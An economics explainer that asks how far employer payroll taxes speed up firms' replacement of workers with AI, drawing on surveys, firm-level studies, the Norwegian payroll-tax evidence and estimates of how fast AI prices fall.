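Former prime minister Rishi Sunak has called for a rethink of taxes on work, because employers pay no equivalent of National Insurance on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin also argues for lower employer contributions as automation spreads, and points to Denmark and New Zealand, which raise almost nothing from them. In Britain they bring in about £108 billion a year, 9% of tax receipts. Lewis Silkin estimates that the extra tax from even a 1% rise in GDP would replace only about £10 billion of that.

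Ministers have so far rejected a levy on companies that replace workers with AI, according to City AM. By November 2026 the Treasury was examining an AI tax, according to a second-hand report in Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Tax* (2026).

A narrower proposal, from the lobby group Universities UK, would extend the exemption to workers under 25. Tax Policy Associates estimates that this would cost £6 billion to £7 billion a year and create 70,000 to 100,000 jobs. Each job would cost £60,000 to £100,000 a year because most of the money would go to employers for people they already employ. The accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg warns that the change might push unemployment onto older workers (Ingham, 2026, *Under-25s NIC cut risks pushing joblessness onto older workers*).

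Tax Policy Associates would rather spend the money on raising the threshold to about £6,500, which would save employers £225 per worker. Because that saving is the same for a part-time cleaner and a manager, it would reduce the reward for cutting jobs without changing the tax on an extra hour of work.

### Does AI replace tasks or assist with them?

In the Census survey, 66% of firms using AI said they used it to help workers with tasks, and 2% reported cutting jobs. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) found that around 90% of firms in the four-country survey saw no effect from AI on employment over the previous three years. In Europe, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment.

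The most detailed answers about replacement come from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 734 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, around the end of 2025. Half said AI would replace no roles at their firm, 44% described some replacement, and the rest were unsure. They mostly expected AI to replace clerical work such as data entry and to enhance professional, technical and sales work. On average, they expected the share of their workforce in routine clerical jobs to fall by about 2 percentage points by 2028.

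Firms that expected AI to replace some roles thought it would cut their total employment by only 0.55% in 2026, while the others expected a gain of 0.22%. Weighted to match the whole economy, the expected loss was about 500,000 jobs, or 0.4%. The expected loss was 1.2% in finance and 0.1% in low-skill services, so firms expected AI to remove a larger share of jobs in a well-paid industry than in the low-paid ones that a tax like Britain's affects most.

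On a scale from 0 to 4, the executives rated reducing labour costs at 2.0 as a reason to invest in AI, well below improving production efficiency at 2.9. A small tax on labour should matter less to firms that aren't mainly trying to cut labour costs. But the executives rated improving labour productivity at 2.7, and for some firms that may mean needing fewer people. AI has also improved a good deal since these surveys.

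Spending records show replacement more directly. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms that bought a lot of work on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT came out. For every $1 drop in their freelance spending, their AI spending rose by about 3 cents. Some of that work may not have gone to AI, since a firm can also drop a task or give it to its own staff. But a firm pays no payroll tax on a freelancer, so the tax can't have caused the switch. If AI did the same work for 3 cents on the dollar, even a 7.65% payroll tax on freelance work would have made no difference.

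Stevens used data from Ramp, which provides company cards and payment software. In a larger study, Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's records with employment histories from the data company Revelio Labs for 21,559 US firms. Firms that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after they adopted it, compared with similar firms that adopted later. Their entry-level jobs grew by 12%. Firms that spent less showed no clear change in staff numbers.

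Ramp has a commercial interest in this result. Two of the three economists work there, and Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* advises young jobseekers to pick employers that use AI. The figures also look too large to be the effect of AI alone. The typical heavy spender was already growing by almost 9% a year before it adopted AI. These firms had an average of 27 employees and initially spent about $900 a month on AI, or $34 per employee. Eighteen months later, the estimated gain in headcount was 32%, around eight or nine people. Firms that were about to expand probably also bought AI, and comparing them with later adopters only partly corrects for this.

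*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) better separates cause from effect. It studies 5,414 multinational firms that could adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Firms review their software contracts on schedules set in advance, so some considered Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after adoption, firms that took it up because of a review were hiring 29% fewer technical staff each quarter. They did not lose more of their existing staff, and their total technical headcount had not clearly changed. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

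Copilot assists programmers but reduced hiring, so a firm that truthfully reports using AI to assist workers may still employ fewer people later. Surveys that count only layoffs would miss this. Norwegian firms also responded to their payroll tax by hiring less rather than firing workers, so researchers studying how a tax affects AI use would need data on hiring as well as layoffs.

None of these studies tests whether labour taxes affect firms' choice between replacing workers and assisting them, and no other study seems to have done so. Ku and colleagues' Norwegian study comes closest, but it covers machines rather than AI. A researcher could test this by combining Raymond and Dillon's method with differences in payroll tax, for example by comparing Copilot's effect on hiring in countries with high and low employer rates.

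### When automating one task makes the others worth more

The split between replacement and assistance also depends on how the tasks in a job affect one another. In the earlier worked examples, the firm compared the cost of a worker with the cost of AI for each task separately. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the dependence between tasks with a cook who follows most but not all of the steps in a recipe.

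Suppose a consultant has 12 hours to gather figures, write a report and agree it with the client. Each task's quality score equals the hours spent on it, and the report is worth $5 times the product of the three scores. With four hours on each task, the report is worth 4 × 4 × 4 × $5 = $320.

Now AI can do any of the tasks with a score of 4, no better than the consultant did. If it gathers the figures, the consultant can spend six hours on each of the other tasks, and the report is worth 4 × 6 × 6 × $5 = $720. If it also writes the report, the consultant can spend all 12 hours with the client, and the report is worth $960. AI alone would produce a report worth $320, so the consultant adds $640, twice as much as before.

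The table shows what happens as AI improves, ignoring the cost of the AI itself.

| AI's score on each task | Report by AI and consultant | Report by AI alone | What the consultant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $320 | – | $320 |
| 4 | $960 | $320 | $640 |
| 8 | $3,840 | $2,560 | $1,280 |
| 11 | $7,260 | $6,655 | $605 |
| 12 | $8,640 | $8,640 | $0 |

The consultant becomes more valuable until AI scores 8, then quickly loses that value as AI approaches the quality a person can reach by focusing on one task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while AI takes over part of their job, and that the usual measures of AI's threat to jobs overstate job losses because they add up the tasks AI can do.

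In this example, the payroll tax rarely affects the firm's decision. At $20 an hour, the consultant costs $240, or $258.36 with a 7.65% tax. The tax leads the firm to drop the consultant only when the consultant adds between $240 and $258.36 in value, which happens when AI scores between about 11.62 and 11.65. At lower scores the firm keeps the consultant even with the tax, and at higher scores it uses AI alone even without the tax.

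The result depends on the firm earning more for better work and keeping the consultant for the full 12 hours. If clients only wanted an adequate report, the firm would use AI to save hours instead, as in the earlier examples, and the tax would matter more. The order of the tasks also matters. The model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) implies that automating one step benefits a firm more when AI can also do the steps next to it, because a person doesn't have to take over in between.

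Raymond and Dillon's results fit the idea that AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks are left for the worker. Copilot reduced hiring most for junior jobs that consisted largely of coding, and firms shifted towards experienced people and jobs that combined some coding with wider design work. A data-entry clerk has few other tasks to spend the saved time on, which may be why finance chiefs expect AI to replace clerical work first.

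## An estimate of how far a payroll tax speeds up replacement by AI

No study has measured what American firms would do with AI if the government abolished the employer's 7.65% payroll tax, so the estimates below extrapolate either from how Norwegian firms reacted to a higher payroll tax or from how fast AI is getting cheaper. They all assume that the government would replace the lost revenue with a tax that had no effect on automation. Judging by the studies of pass-through, abolition might save employers the full 7.65% at first, but no more than about 3.8% in the long run.

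### Scaling up the Norwegian result

Norway's payroll tax rose by 5.8 points more at some firms than at others, and the share of the harder-hit firms that imported automation goods rose by 2.1 points from 23%. Wages hardly changed, so this is roughly the effect when none of the tax is passed on to workers through lower wages. If the effect is proportional to the size of the tax, a 7.65% tax would raise the share by 2.1 × 7.65 ÷ 5.8, or about 2.8 points. Ku and colleagues report a standard error of 0.8 points, which becomes about 1.1 after scaling.

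| Pass-through to wages | Labour cost the tax adds | Extrapolated fall in share of firms buying automation goods | 95% range | Fall relative to the 23% base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.65% | 2.8 points | 0.7 to 4.8 | 12% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 1.4 points | 0.4 to 2.4 | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | none | – | none |

The ranges account for statistical noise in the Norwegian data but not for the larger uncertainty about whether American firms choosing AI today would behave like Norwegian firms choosing machines in 2004.

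Leaving out oil-related industries lowers the Norwegian estimate from 2.8 points to 2.4. Using each firm's exact tax rise lowers it to about 1.5, and the true effect could be zero. Among large firms alone, the estimate is about 4.8 points, a sixth of their starting share of 29%, while medium-sized firms showed no effect. The American figure would therefore depend heavily on how many people work at large firms.

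Norway's result also comes from a tax rise, and abolishing the American tax would probably do more to prevent future purchases than to reverse past ones.

The Census Bureau survey projected that the share of American firms using AI would rise by four points in six months. At that pace, the 2.8 points would take about four months. This is a rough estimate for AI use in general. It is a poor estimate for replacement, because most of those firms use AI to assist workers.

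### Why a falling price turns the tax into a head start

Suppose AI would cost *c* to do a task today, and that this cost falls at a constant rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *c* × e^(−*gt*). Write *W* for the wages the firm would save and *τ* for the tax rate. Without the tax, the firm switches to AI when

*c* × e^(−*gt*) = *W*

With the tax, it switches when

*c* × e^(−*gt*) = *W*(1 + *τ*)

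Solving each equation for *t* and subtracting gives the time by which the tax brings the switch forward:

ln(1 + *τ*) / *g*

Both *W* and *c* drop out, so the head start is the same for cheap and expensive tasks. If AI's cost halves every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.69. With a 7.65% tax, the head start is 0.0737 ÷ 0.69, or 0.106 years, which is about 39 days. If wages absorb half of the tax, the head start is about 20 days. For a programmer whose earnings have already passed the Social Security cap, the tax on another hour is 1.45% and the head start is about 8 days.

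The formula also works for the choice between assisting a worker and replacing one, as long as both kinds of AI get cheaper at the same rate. In the earlier example, replacing the worker costs $155 more in AI than assisting does, and saves $150 in wages, or $161.48 with the tax. If AI's cost halves every year, the extra AI cost will fall to $150 in 17 days, and the firm would then replace the worker even without the tax. With the tax, the firm would have switched 22 days ago, when the extra AI cost was $161.48.

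Actual AI prices tend to drop when a new model comes out. If the price halved overnight once a year, the tax would not change when firms automate most tasks. But for about one task in nine, the new price would fall between the worker's cost without the tax and the cost with it, and the firm would automate that task a year earlier. The average speedup across all tasks would still be 39 days.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

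Estimates of the price decline vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games, and found that it falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could get 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

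The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. The slower rate is probably more relevant to a firm that waits until a capability is well proven.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. On a science test, it fell 31-fold for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They also found that the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year because they are larger and do more reasoning.

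The slower estimates come from the prices AI companies charge per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) estimates that these prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, with no clear trend for flagship models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) adjusts token prices for model capability and finds that they fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from better models that cost about as much as the ones they overtook.

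| Measure of AI's price | Yearly fall | Extrapolated head start, no pass-through | Extrapolated head start, half passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all scores | 13-fold | 10 days | 5 days |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7-fold | 17 days | 9 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | 1.7-fold | 51 days | 26 days |
| Du, economy models | 47% | 43 days | 22 days |
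| Du, mid-tier models | 36% | 60 days | 31 days |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 40% | 53 days | 27 days |
| Zhu, same model over time | 7% | about a year | about 6 months |

Zhu's 40% is uncertain, and across its 95% range the head start would run from 30 days to eight months. The last row applies to a firm that sticks with one model, perhaps because switching would mean testing everything again. A firm that always moves to the cheapest adequate model is closer to the first row.

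All of these figures are for tokens or test questions, but a firm cares about the cost of a finished task. Zhu tried to measure that cost too but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026.

The cost per task might fall slowly, partly because AI now uses far more tokens. The consultancy Gartner (2026) says that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the tokens AI generates per task have grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. Gartner also expects AI companies to keep part of the savings from cheaper computing.

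Much of that growth comes from AI doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, estimates that the best models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage has not risen. If so, few of these tasks are close to the point where a person and AI cost the same. AI would have to become more than 30 times as expensive before a 7.65% tax affected the choice, so something other than price must be holding firms back.

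### When quality or integration sets the pace

The quality of AI work is the obvious candidate. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*.

A firm can often make up for AI's poor quality by having staff check and correct its output. But the firm pays payroll tax on that work too, so the tax hardly affects whether it uses AI. Suppose a worker's wages for a task are $100, and an AI attempt costs $3. Without the tax, using AI saves money if the wages for checking and correcting are less than $97. With the tax, the limit is $97.21. The tax therefore changes the decision only if those wages are between $97 and $97.21.

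The tax matters more when the obstacle to replacement is a large, slowly falling cost that the firm pays to outsiders, such as the cost of connecting AI to old customer records. For example, suppose a system would cost $210,000 a year, including installation costs spread over time, and would replace four clerks who earn $50,000 each. The clerks cost $200,000 without payroll tax and $215,300 with it, so the firm buys the system only because of the tax.

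If the system's cost fell by 5% a year, the formula would give a head start of 17 months. Wage growth would shorten this by making the clerks more expensive. With wages rising 3% a year, the head start would be about 11 months. If wages absorbed half of the tax, the head start would be about half as long.

The tax could have a lasting effect if prices stopped falling, because a task within its range would then stay there. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but seven months is too short to show that the decline has ended.

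Better tools for assisting workers can have a similar effect. Write *q* for the rate at which they reduce the hours a worker still has to put in. Assistance then gets cheaper alongside replacement, and the head start becomes

ln(1 + *τ*) / (*g* − *q*)

If AI's cost halves every year and the worker's remaining hours halve every two years, the head start doubles to 78 days. If the hours fall as fast as AI's cost, the gap between the two options never closes. A task that starts out marginal then stays marginal, so the payroll tax can continue to determine whether the firm assists or replaces the worker. But each decision involves less money because fewer hours of work remain.

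The case for a large effect therefore depends on costs that change slowly, which nobody has measured across firms. For AI that a firm rents and can easily swap for a newer model, the best guess seems to be that a payroll tax speeds up replacement by a few weeks. For projects that need a lot of installation work, a speedup of several months to a year or more is plausible.

### The tax beside what firms spend on AI

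Payroll tax is large compared with what most firms spend on AI. In March 2026, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked American executives for their firms' total spending on AI, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support (*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, 2026). Spending averaged $1,358 per employee in 2025, and the executives expected $2,068 in 2026. The payroll tax on a $60,000 salary is $4,590, more than twice the 2026 figure.

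A few heavy spenders pull up the average. More than half of firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470, and manufacturers nearly $900. The spending includes IT staff and training, so some of it is wages, on which firms owe payroll tax.

But a firm saves payroll tax only if AI reduces its paid hours. Suppose a firm with 100 employees, each paid $60,000, spends $2,068 per employee on AI. To cover that cost by cutting jobs alone, it would have to cut 3.4 jobs without the payroll tax and 3.2 with it, a difference of about a quarter of a job.

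Most firms don't seem to expect AI to pay for itself in this way. The executives thought AI would reduce their demand for workers with degrees by 0.8% and for workers without degrees by 1.1% over the next 12 months. Cutting 1% of jobs would save about $646 per employee, including $46 in payroll tax. That total is less than a third of the expected spending. The rest would have to come from more or better work, or from savings in later years.

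Abolishing the tax could increase spending on AI if firms short of cash used part of the saving, as some Swedish firms seem to have done. A firm that put 5% of the $4,590 it initially saved on each worker paid $60,000 into AI would spend $230 more per employee. That is 11% of the average AI budget per employee and more than the typical firm's entire AI budget per employee.

### More AI, or more replacement?

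The tax speeds up assistance as well as replacement. Suppose a worker does a task alone at first, then with AI's help, and finally AI does it alone. If all AI gets cheaper at the same rate, and the worker's hours with AI's help stay the same, the tax brings both changes forward by the same amount, which is 39 days if AI's cost halves every year. The period of assistance therefore starts and ends earlier but lasts just as long.

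The tax can still change how many tasks are in each stage at any given moment. The table assumes a 39-day head start and shows two made-up economies, one where many tasks are moving into assistance and few are moving out, and one where the reverse is true.

| Tasks changing each year | Effect of the tax on assisted tasks | Effect on tasks AI does alone | Effect on all AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% start using assistance, 2% move from assistance to AI alone | +0.43 points | +0.21 points | +0.64 points |
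| 2% start using assistance, 6% move from assistance to AI alone | −0.43 points | +0.64 points | +0.21 points |

The payroll tax increases total AI use and replacement in both rows, but it increases assistance only in the first. The US is probably closer to the first row now, since few of the firms using AI in the Census survey had cut jobs. If so, abolishing the tax now would slow the spread of assistance more than that of replacement. That could reverse later, as AI becomes reliable enough to work without supervision.

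It could also be wrong already, because assistance and replacement may not get cheaper at the same speed. AI that works alone has to be more reliable than an assistant whose mistakes a worker can catch, and reliability may improve more slowly than token prices fall. Suppose the cost of assistance falls 13-fold a year, while the extra cost of going from assistance to replacement halves only every two years. The tax would then bring assistance forward by 10 days and replacement by 78, so each task would spend about two months less in the assisted stage. The tax would therefore steer firms towards replacing workers, by an amount that depends almost entirely on how fast AI that works alone gets cheaper.
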